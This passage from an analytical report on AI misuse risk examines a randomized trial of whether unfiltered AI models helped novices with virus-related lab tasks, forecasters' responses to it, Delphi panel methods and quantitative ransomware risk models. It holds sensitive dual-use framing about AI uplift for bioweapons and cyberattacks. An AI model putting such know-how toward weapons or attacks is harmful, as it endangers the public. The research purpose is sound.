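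AI could increase the risk without actually helping anyone, if enough people believed it would help them. Righetti allows for this effect by assuming that people without PhDs become twice as likely to try because they know AI has improved their chances. If that belief were false and only the number of attempts changed, his total would rise from 0.16% to about 0.20%, since most of the new attackers would fail. It would rise to about 0.69% if their skills improved but they were no more likely to try. False beliefs therefore look like a fairly small part of the danger from lone attackers, but the doubling is a guess. If people without PhDs became ten times as likely to try, the total would reach 0.54% even if their skills didn't improve.

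Research on uplift could itself encourage such beliefs. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* acknowledges that its results might attract the wrong kind of attention, but defends publishing them on the grounds that hiding the evidence would make safeguards harder to design.

Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that governments' beliefs about their rivals may push them towards biological weapons more than AI's actual capabilities do. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that leaders generally assume the worst about each other's actions, and that suspicion in one area of rivalry spreads to others. American politicians and executives talk openly about keeping their lead in AI and denying its benefits to China. Paxton thinks China could take this as a threat and come to suspect the United States of wanting a biological weapon. Any precautions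 China took might then alarm the United States and start an arms race, even if AI were of little use for making weapons.

An uplift trial can't test this argument, because it measures what people can do with AI, not what leaders believe about it. Righetti's chain doesn't cover the argument either, because it leaves out states. So someone who accepts Paxton's view could agree with every number in the table and still be much more worried about biological weapons than Righetti's total would suggest.

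## Did a laboratory trial change forecasts of biological risk?

Brent and McKelvey's dispute with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley over written guidance can be tested by experiment, unlike most disputes about misuse. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran a large trial of whether AI helps novices in the laboratory. FRI asked forecasters for their estimates of risk before and after the result.

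### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. A statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

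The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they could not ask another person for help. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. Three of the five tasks, called the "core" tasks, together represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three.

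Five people with the internet alone managed this (6.6%), and four people with AI (5.2%). The results for the separate tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
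| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The largest difference was in growing cells. If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off for significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (80% succeeded with AI, 63% without) and statistically significant. This is some evidence that AI helped, but with this many tasks and two ways of counting participants, one significant result would not be very surprising even if AI had no effect. The AI group also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner.

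Hong and colleagues then divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached each of 21 steps. That count overstates the AI group's advantage, because participants had to pass the early steps of a task to reach the later ones, so a small early lead is counted again at later steps.

### What the trial could have missed

Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished in either group that the trial could detect only a large effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only 36% of the time. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would have found one 73% of the time.

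After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues decided to combine all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. AI may therefore have slightly hurt these novices' chances, made no difference or helped moderately, but it probably did not make them three or four times as successful. The trial did not test whether participants could obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so even the nine people who completed the core tasks did not show that they could have made a virus on their own.

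### What forecasters had expected

Parry and colleagues asked their 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the trial's results before they were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters came closest to the actual results, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, and the biosecurity experts were in between.

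That ranking is not very firm. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled their respondents, the same order appeared in just over 75% of the samples. None of their four comparisons between groups was statistically significant. Everyone was also forecasting a single trial, in which four of 77 people succeeded, and that result is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 13%. The superforecasters' forecast of 16% is slightly above that range, and the virologists' 40% is far above it.

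The virologists seem to have been wrong mainly about novices, though, and less about AI. Perhaps people who work in a laboratory every day forget how hard it was to begin. The virologists' two medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters and 2.25 for the whole sample. For the core tasks, Hong and colleagues' combined model gives an estimate of 1.3, with a range from 0.7 to 2.4. The virologists may therefore have been the closest on uplift, although a ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individuals thought.

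Before the trial, experts had been arguing about both how much a novice can do unaided and how much AI adds. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), says the first question was a major point of disagreement and counts the new baseline for unaided novices among the trial's most useful results.

### What people did with the answer

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the result and asked again about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

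A fall of a third is fairly large for one experiment, but the same people's forecasts of whether novices could make a virus fell much more. One would expect this if an outbreak also depends on how many people want to cause one and whether the virus spreads, neither of which the trial investigated.

The first survey had already suggested that respondents disagreed mainly about something other than novices' skill. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 respondents who had best predicted the trial's results. Their median forecast of an outbreak was 0.18%, not far below the whole sample's 0.3%. The middle half of their forecasts ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than 70-fold range, compared with a 200-fold range for the whole sample. On a logarithmic scale, the better forecasters' range was about four fifths as wide as the whole sample's, so people who were roughly right about the trial still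 disagreed about the danger.

The fall in the median may not be entirely due to the trial. If forecasts fell because the result was surprising, people who expected it should have changed theirs less. Yet the median of the 15 best forecasters fell to 0.10%, a proportionally bigger drop than the whole sample's. With so few people, this could be chance, or even these forecasters may have expected AI to help more than it did.

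### Why the forecasts moved closer together

Forecasts were also much less spread out in the second survey. Parry and colleagues suggest two causes, the trial result and seeing everyone else's predictions, but their design cannot separate them. Someone at 1% who learns that the median is 0.3% has a reason to lower their forecast regardless of the trial, and someone at 0.005% has a reason to raise theirs. Some of the nine people who raised their forecasts may have done so for this reason, since a disappointing result for AI is no obvious reason to worry more. Twelve of the original respondents did not reply to the second survey, and if their views were unusually extreme, their absence would narrow the spread even if nobody changed their mind.

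Some of the narrowing could also be arithmetic. If the trial persuaded everybody to cut their forecast by a third, a person at 1% would go to 0.67%, and a person at 0.005% would go to 0.0033%. They would be closer in percentage points, but the first would still think an outbreak 200 times as likely as the second.

FRI could have measured the trial's separate effect by showing half the respondents only the result and the other half only each other's forecasts. Participants in the 2022 tournament also saw what others thought and hardly changed their forecasts, which weakly suggests that the trial result mattered. However, the questions that divided those participants most were about the end of the century.

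### What a different result would have done

Parry and colleagues also asked about hypothetical future trials. The median forecast of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat with newer models found that 25% of the AI group completed the core tasks while the internet group stayed at 5%. It would rise to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

One way to understand why five times the skill means only about twice the risk is to divide the risk into a part that grows in proportion to novices' success, *N*, and a part that does not depend on it, *F*:

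*F* + *N* = 0.3%

*F* + 5*N* = 0.7%

These give *N* = 0.1% and *F* = 0.2%. For a trial in which half of the participants succeed, ten times the starting rate, the same formula gives 0.2% + 10 × 0.1% = 1.2%, close to the 1.3% that people gave. The median answers are therefore consistent with novices accounting for about a third of the present risk, and everything else, including skilled attackers, states and laboratory accidents, accounting for the rest. The split is rough because a fivefold uplift would also be a sign that AI had become more capable in general, and people probably allowed for that.

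Few of the forecasters expected a fivefold uplift. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030, and the middle half of the 2026 answers fell between 6% and 7.5%. A fivefold uplift would therefore be a warning sign to them, but the question of whether a repeat will find one has little value of information because they think it unlikely.

Forecasters gave these cautious numbers just after they had overestimated how much AI would help a beginner in a laboratory. Earlier, they had underestimated how well AI would do on a written virology test.

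### The same models on written tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reported a much larger effect in February 2026, the same month as the trial's results. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87. The study used eight sets of biological questions and computer-based problems, and participants had up to 13 hours for some of them. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did longer tasks, usually one each.

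Both studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, so progress in AI can't explain the difference between their results. The lowest plausible uplift on written tasks is about the same as the highest plausible uplift in the laboratory. One study measured accuracy and the other measured completed tasks, but the September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes from them that AI may help much more with digital work than with physical work.

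The written study also has weaknesses. Ten people is a small group, some participants had experience testing language models, and the experts whom the novices outscored had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Its most useful finding here may be that the models often did better alone than novices did with the models' help. The novices' answers were missing some of what the models could provide, even on written tasks that involved no laboratory work.

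Other studies have found a similar gap. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that working researchers use AI heavily but benefit less from it in the laboratory. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* found little evidence that AI helped people complete whole attacks.

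### Was the problem hands or advice?

Whether AI can give a novice practical skill looked like a single crux, and the trial answered that question only for one particular summer. People who accept the answer can still disagree about the reason for it. One explanation is that laboratory work is a craft. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology with plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and failing repeatedly under their guidance. On this view, a high score on a written test does not reliably predict success in the laboratory, and a better chatbot will not change that much.

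Some of the trial's details fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells or careful technique look like. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

But more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells with no teacher and no AI, even though this is the sort of work people are supposed to learn from a mentor. AI users did worst relative to the others at assembling DNA, part of which is done entirely on a computer.

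Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied that task for SecureBio and RAND by reading the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 got as far as requesting materials and 12 finished. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 people used the wrong components in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded. Many had requested both right and wrong components and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, so most failures seemed to come from the hands-on work. The 12 who finished are 21% of those 56, but 41% of the 29 who could have succeeded.

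The 41% is probably too high for the whole group, since people who spotted the right components may also have been better at the rest of the work, but it can serve as an upper estimate. If good advice had given all 60 people a 41% chance, about 25 would have finished the task, twice as many as did. The share completing all three tasks would also have doubled, to about 10%, if the other tasks stayed as hard as before and success in one did not depend on success in another. That is far below the 27% the median forecaster had expected, but above what most forecasters now predict for 2026.

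### Do the results apply to newer models?

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and that the mid-2025 models were much worse at answering badly written questions. A second trial with current models could therefore narrow the disagreement. People who think participants were limited mainly by their manual skill should expect results much like the first trial's, while those who blame the models' advice should expect the AI group to outperform the other group, especially in the task where the advice was worst.

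Nobody seems to have published such a repeat. In November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. The UK AI Security Institute's findings suggest more uplift, but they don't replace a repeat of the trial. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recovering a virus. That is closer to the written study than to Active Site's trial. The institute also reported from internal work that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. But five of Active Site's novices succeeded at all three core tasks without AI, so success is evidence of uplift only with a comparison group.

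Even after a repeat of the trial, people could still disagree about how closely paid volunteers resemble an attacker. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the models to examine, and nobody could study at home. A determined attacker might use AI more skilfully and for longer, but would also have to find materials and premises without attracting attention. METR accepts that nobody yet knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world. It also wants trials that test whether AI helps teams of experts. These will be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

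The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and AI companies released four leading models while it was under way. METR proposes running such a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker written tests are still reliable. It also argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good safeguards take months to develop.

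## What do Delphi panels separate and what do they mix?

Researchers can run a laboratory trial to measure how much AI helps a novice grow cells, but not to find out how many criminals will take up ransomware once AI makes it easier. To estimate such numbers, they often use a *Delphi panel*, a group of experts who give anonymous estimates in rounds, see each other's answers and reasons, and may revise. Two recent projects on AI misuse used these panels differently. One asked 272 experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The other asked nine experts to estimate separate inputs from which a computer could calculate the expected damage.

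### How a Delphi panel works

The method comes from RAND. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described an experiment in which they questioned a group of experts repeatedly, with "controlled opinion feedback" in between. "Controlled" means that the organisers decide what each expert learns about the others' views, so the most senior or talkative person in the room can't dominate. A typical panel runs like this:

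1. The organisers choose the experts and write a question with a numerical answer.
2. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
3. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers, usually the median and the interquartile range, along with the reasons but no names.
4. The experts answer again, and may keep or change their estimates.
5. After a few rounds the organisers report a statistic, such as the final median, as the group's answer.

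Helmer later added some pressure at the fourth step. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organisers invite anyone outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider their answer.

### Learning or conformity?

Panelists' answers usually end up closer together than they began. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reported that in most of RAND's experiments the spread of answers shrank with every round. The experts may have learned from each other, or they may have changed their answers to avoid standing out.

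Suppose five experts put the chance of an attack at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 30%, and the one at 30% knows about a weakness that the others have never heard of. If this expert explains it, the others may learn from it and raise their estimates. But writing an explanation takes effort, and in biosecurity or cybersecurity it may be too dangerous to circulate. The expert may instead drop to 5% to avoid having to defend 30%, and the panel then loses its only well-informed estimate. The final estimates are close together in both cases, so readers can't tell from the spread which one happened.

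Researchers could find out by showing half a panel only the numbers and the other half only the reasons, or by using questions whose answers they already know. There is some evidence for learning, since *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used a descendant of Delphi, cites research in which sharing information made forecasts of this type more accurate. But Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it for everything except informal exercises. His criticism is half a century old, but it is still hard to answer for catastrophic misuse because there are hardly any outcomes to check the forecasts against.

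### Two alternatives

The IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate") is designed to let experts learn from each other with less pressure to conform. As *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* explains, each expert first privately gives a best estimate with a lower and an upper limit. The group then discusses the results, everyone privately estimates again, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically. Unlike in a classic Delphi panel, the experts talk to each other directly, and nobody asks outliers to justify or change their estimates. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (2025) deliberately did not seek consensus, to protect individual judgements from group pressure. According to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, the protocol has helped groups predict accurately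 which research findings other scientists would be able to replicate. This is a useful test because the predictions can eventually be checked against replication results.

The risk analyst Roger Cooke's method instead gives some experts more weight than others. The experts first answer test questions from their own field to which the organisers know the answers. For each question, they give a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the truth. An expert's confidence is about right if the ranges contain the truth in nine cases out of ten, but an expert whose ranges contain it in only four is overconfident and gets little or no weight. An expert who is always right because they give enormous ranges also gets less weight, since their answers aren't informative.

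Cooke's weights depend on accuracy, not on reputation or agreement with the group, so experts gain nothing by conforming. However, the test questions have to resemble the real ones. An organiser could test cybersecurity experts on last year's ransom payments, but there is no obvious way to test anyone on epidemics that terrorists start with AI's help.

All three methods are ways of combining answers. If a question mixes facts with values, the combined answer will mix them too.

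### The panel of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study of 24 risks from AI. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers and the comments behind them. Each expert estimated the severity only of risks they claimed to know about. Eighty-four did so for "weapons and cyberattacks", the category closest to catastrophic misuse, though it also includes autonomous weapons that states build for their own armies.

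The experts distributed 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. They did this once for a "business as usual" future, with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a future with "pragmatic mitigations". On average they gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) and a 12% chance with the mitigations.

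Nobody knows which restrictions the fall of nine percentage points refers to, so it isn't a clear estimate of *d*, the reduction in risk from a restriction. Saeri and colleagues defined pragmatic mitigations only as "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. Judging whether a policy is cost-effective also involves values. An expert who cares a lot about scientific openness may not consider a ban on publishing model weights cost-effective, and so may leave it out. That expert would then predict a smaller fall than a colleague who included the ban, even if they agreed about what it would achieve. One panel member, commenting on unsafe use of AI, called "cost-effective" the "troublesome term" and noted that people don't economise on safety in nuclear power.

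### The price of a death

The severity scale covers ten areas of harm, so experts could compare risks as different as bioweapons and loss of privacy. These are the top three levels for three of the areas.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
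| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

An event counts at a given level if it meets any one of that level's descriptions. But anyone who treats two events at the same level as equally bad accepts an exchange rate between human harm and money. The catastrophic level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 a death. The substantial level runs from one casualty or $1 million to 99 casualties or $100 million, which implies about $1 million a casualty at both ends. At the top of the severe level, the rate is $10,000 a death.

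Other studies and laws imply very different rates. The survey of forecasters before and after Active Site's laboratory trial defined a large outbreak as one that kills 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that new laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion.

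| Threshold | Deaths | Money | Implied price of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 272-expert panel | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Outbreak survey | 100,000 | $1 trillion | $10 million |
| California and New York laws | 50 (or serious injuries) | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Metaculus question | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |

The people who wrote these thresholds probably didn't mean to put a price on a life. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after people testing the survey said it was too low. Some risks were already costing more than $10 billion a year, so the change made sense, but it also multiplied the implied price of a death by ten.

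The choice of scale can even change which of two disasters is rated worse. On the panel's scale, a cyberattack that costs $150 billion and kills 200 people would be catastrophic, while an epidemic that costs $50 billion and kills 200,000 people would be only severe. If the outbreak survey's standard were applied to both, only the epidemic would meet it. Two experts who agreed completely about what will happen could therefore give different probabilities of "catastrophe" just because they answered different surveys.

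Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their anchors may not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They propose a separate Delphi study to agree on a better scale. That would make the scale more consistent, but AI experts have no special authority on how many deaths are as bad as the loss of democracy.

The scale may also have led experts to answer different factual questions. One expert took the threshold for catastrophe to be $20 billion of damage a year, apparently by spreading $100 billion over five years, and wrote that AI-assisted cyberattacks already do far more damage than that. On this reading, ordinary cybercrime can add up to a catastrophe without any single dramatic attack. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, including spending on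 defence, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At $500 billion a year, AI would need to cause only 4% of the cost to reach $100 billion over five years.

An expert who thought of the threshold this way should have given a probability close to 100%, while someone who pictured a single enormous attack might have said 5%. If one expert in six gave the first answer and the rest gave the second, the average would be about 21%. Nobody knows how the panel divided, but the example shows that the average can be 21% even if no expert believes the chance of a particular disaster is 21%.

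### Responsibility and top concerns

The panel also rated how responsible seven types of organisation or person are for dealing with each risk. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of capability, causal influence and obligation. The first two are factual questions about whether a company can prevent misuse of its model and how much it contributes to the harm, while obligation is a question of values about whether it ought to take the lead. Two experts could both give a developer four out of five, one because it has the best engineers and the other because it makes the profits.

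Some of the disagreement was over what "responsible" means. One expert, commenting on fraud, rated governments and regulators as only minimally responsible because their job is to make others deal with a risk. The expert compared calling them responsible to saying that judges are responsible for crimes. Someone who thinks governments should pass strict laws could agree with this description of their job and still give them the top score.

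Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreements about responsibility as "largely normative" and those about who is vulnerable to each risk as "largely empirical". This seems plausible, but a single rating for responsibility can't confirm it. They acknowledge that they did not ask separately who could act, who should act and whose action would make the difference. They also define consensus fairly generously, as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median on a five-point scale and a majority exactly on it. The panel could therefore reach consensus that an organisation is "highly" responsible even though some members thought it only "moderately" so and others "primarily" so.

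All the experts were also asked to choose up to three risks that concerned them most, and values may explain some of the differences between their choices and the severity estimates. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, about twice the 12.5% expected if everyone chose three risks at random. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth among the concerns but only twentieth in severity. Perhaps the experts care about a loss of independence that the severity scale doesn't capture, which would be a matter of values. Or perhaps the risk came to mind easily because they see it every day. The difference may also reflect who answered, since everyone could choose any risk as a concern, but only those who claimed expertise in a risk estimated its severity.

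### The gap with the forecasting tournaments

Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030, from 0.01% to 0.35%. The panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is 60 times the top of that range and 2,100 times the bottom. They also point out that their definition of a catastrophe is more lenient. The 2022 tournament required the deaths of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, while the panel required one million deaths or one of the other harms.

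By a rough calculation, the different death tolls could plausibly explain the whole gap at the top of the tournaments' range, but explaining the gap at the bottom takes a much stronger assumption. Going from one million deaths to 800 million takes almost three tenfold increases. If each increase makes a disaster about four times rarer, an event with a 21% chance at the lower threshold would have a 0.35% chance at the higher one. To get down to 0.01%, each increase would have to make it about 14 times rarer. Purely financial disasters explain some more of the gap, because the panel counts them even if nobody dies.

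The panel and the tournament also differed in ways unrelated to definitions. The panel's figure is an average, which a few very high answers can raise, while the tournament reported medians. The panel met three years later, after rapid progress in AI. Its members were specialists in AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues accept that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. But the tournament counted every way AI could cause a catastrophe, while the panel's 21% covers only weapons and cyberattacks. Finding out how much disagreement would remain under a common definition would require asking the same people both questions.

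The outbreak survey is a partial check on the panel's 21%. Its median forecast of 0.3% for 2028 would amount to about 1.5% over five years, even though its threshold was only a tenth as many deaths. Either the panel was far more worried about biological attacks than the survey's forecasters were, or most of the 21% came from something else, such as the cost of cybercrime.

### Asking experts only for the parts

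SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, modeled nine types of cyberattack rather than ask anyone for the probability of a catastrophe. The types in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Each model specifies an attacker, a target and a method. In one, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a business with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its website, steals and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom.

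The models divide the risk into four factors:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of each step, because the attackers have to complete several, such as getting into the network and then moving through it. If each of four steps has an 80% chance, the attack succeeds 41% of the time. If AI raised each chance to 90%, it would succeed 66% of the time.

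Murray and colleagues first estimated every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using past incidents and the advice of specialists. They then linked the factors to two tests of AI's hacking ability. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, which can be ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench consists of real software flaws that people found in return for rewards. For each factor, the experts considered increasingly difficult tasks. They assumed that AI could solve every task up to a certain level and estimated, for example, how many criminal groups would then attempt a given type of attack.

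Nine cybersecurity experts did this for the ransomware model, following the IDEA protocol. Each expert gave 50 estimates. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed the results in an online workshop led by superforecasters and estimated everything again. A computer then repeatedly drew values from one expert's ranges at a time and multiplied them. The resulting spread of possible damages preserves the experts' uncertainty and their disagreements.

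### Where the cybersecurity experts disagreed

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about probabilities, such as the chance of completing a step. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a ransom has no upper limit.

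At the workshop, the experts gave their reasons for these differences, and most were factual cruxes. Some experts expected few new attackers because they thought the main obstacle to joining a ransomware gang wasn't technical. LockBit, a well-known gang, required a deposit of one bitcoin from its partners. Others thought newcomers could do without a gang by using old ransomware code that anyone can download. The experts also disagreed about whether AI that is good at hacking would be good at negotiating a ransom. Researchers could test this directly, and the answer would matter because neither Cybench nor BountyBench measures negotiation.

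The experts also seem to have made mistakes. One seems to have overlooked the starting value for a factor and gave an estimate a third as high, which would imply that AI hinders the attackers. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability, and may have been careless or may have concluded that AI makes no difference to that factor.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as they arguably should if everyone has the same information. The correlation averaged 0.38, but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. A low correlation may mean that an expert is overconfident, or that they know something the others don't, like the expert who said 30% in the earlier example.

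### Simulated experts

The nine models together needed thousands of estimates, more than nine people could provide, so Murray and colleagues also used simulated experts. They instructed an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and compared its estimates with the human ones for the ransomware model.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the humans predicted a much larger increase in total damage, sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps because one AI model simulated all five. They sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI, which makes little sense because the more capable AI can do everything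 the weaker one can.

The other eight models rely entirely on simulated experts to estimate the effect of AI. In seven of the nine models, AI at the level of October 2025 increased the expected damage. The damage fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' reason was that unreliable AI tools could get in the way of skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that the answers also left out some of the extreme cases that the original estimates had allowed for. Suppose an attack is equally likely to cost $1 million, $1 million or $10 million, an average of $4 million. If a simulated expert replaces these with $1 million, $1.5 million and $2 million, the middle value rises but the average falls to $1.5 million. The model would then show AI reducing the damage only because the expert had ignored the worst case.

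Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their numbers, and AI has improved a lot since October 2025. Their models are more useful for showing where experts disagree than for estimating the current risk.

### Which design finds the cruxes?

For that purpose, SaferAI's design is clearly better than the large panel's. Suppose two experts both think AI will triple the damage from a type of attack.

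| | Without AI | Expert A, with AI | Expert B, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 600 | 200 |
| Attacks per group per year | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Expected annual damage** | **$100 million** | **$300 million** | **$300 million** |

A and B would appear to agree in a survey about total damage. Their separate estimates show that they disagree on two factual questions, which require different evidence. Investigators could check A's view by counting criminal groups, and researchers could check B's by testing how often attackers succeed with and without AI.

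SaferAI's models also keep values out of most of the questions, since nobody has to put a dollar value on democracy. But they do this partly by counting only economic harm. Murray and colleagues chose dollars for simplicity, although they note that cyberattacks can kill. Some experts in the workshop raised the possibility that criminals would use AI to threaten hospital patients, but the model counts this only if it increases the ransom or the cost of recovery. It gives no weight to a patient's death itself, which is as much a value judgement as the panel's $100,000.

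The design also takes a lot of work and has a narrow scope. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts to find nine, and the work took weeks or months for one type of attack. The design also depends on good data about ordinary attacks, which barely exists for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same approach to biological risk and found the evidence too limited to produce a defensible number. The large panel covered 24 risks, including some that are very hard to divide into steps.

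Neither project provides a usable estimate of *d*. The large panel's nine-point fall refers to an unspecified set of policies, and SaferAI modelled attackers with full access to AI, so its results can't show what restricting access would achieve. Murray and colleagues say they could add another factor for the chance that an attacker gets past a model's safeguards. Anterola and colleagues did add a factor for how widely a company releases its model, but they chose the factor's values themselves, as an illustration.

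A large panel could separate facts from values better without building a full model. It could ask separately for the probability of a million deaths and of a $100 billion loss, and let readers decide how the two compare. Doing this for all ten areas of harm, 24 risks and two scenarios would take 480 sets of estimates instead of 48, more than most experts would tolerate. Separating deaths from money for weapons and cyberattacks alone would add only two sets.

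## How much of the stated disagreement is about values?

Forecasting studies and Delphi panels cover values only if their organisers think to ask about them. Another approach is to collect arguments people have already made in public and count what they disagree about. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) did this with the Lex Fridman Podcast, which features two- to three-hour interviews with researchers and technology executives. It used language models to analyse 491 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026 and found that only about one in nine of the basic disagreements over existential risk from AI was about values. It did not measure disagreement about misuse, where there are reasons to expect a different result.

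### Five types of premise

A premise is a claim that supports a conclusion. Koçak and colleagues sort premises into five types.

| Type | What the premise is about | Example from the podcast |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | What a term covers | True connection requires being deeply seen and understood (Eugenia Kuyda, chatbot entrepreneur) |
| Current fact | What is or was the case | Chatbots add little to search engines and libraries for someone designing a bioweapon (Yann LeCun, AI researcher) |
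| Forecast | What will happen | AI that surpasses people will emerge gradually (LeCun) |
| Causal | What leads to what | Automation produces wealth gaps (Ray Dalio, investor) |
| Evaluative | What is good, bad or desirable | Moving people from worse jobs to better ones is desirable (Sam Altman, head of OpenAI) |

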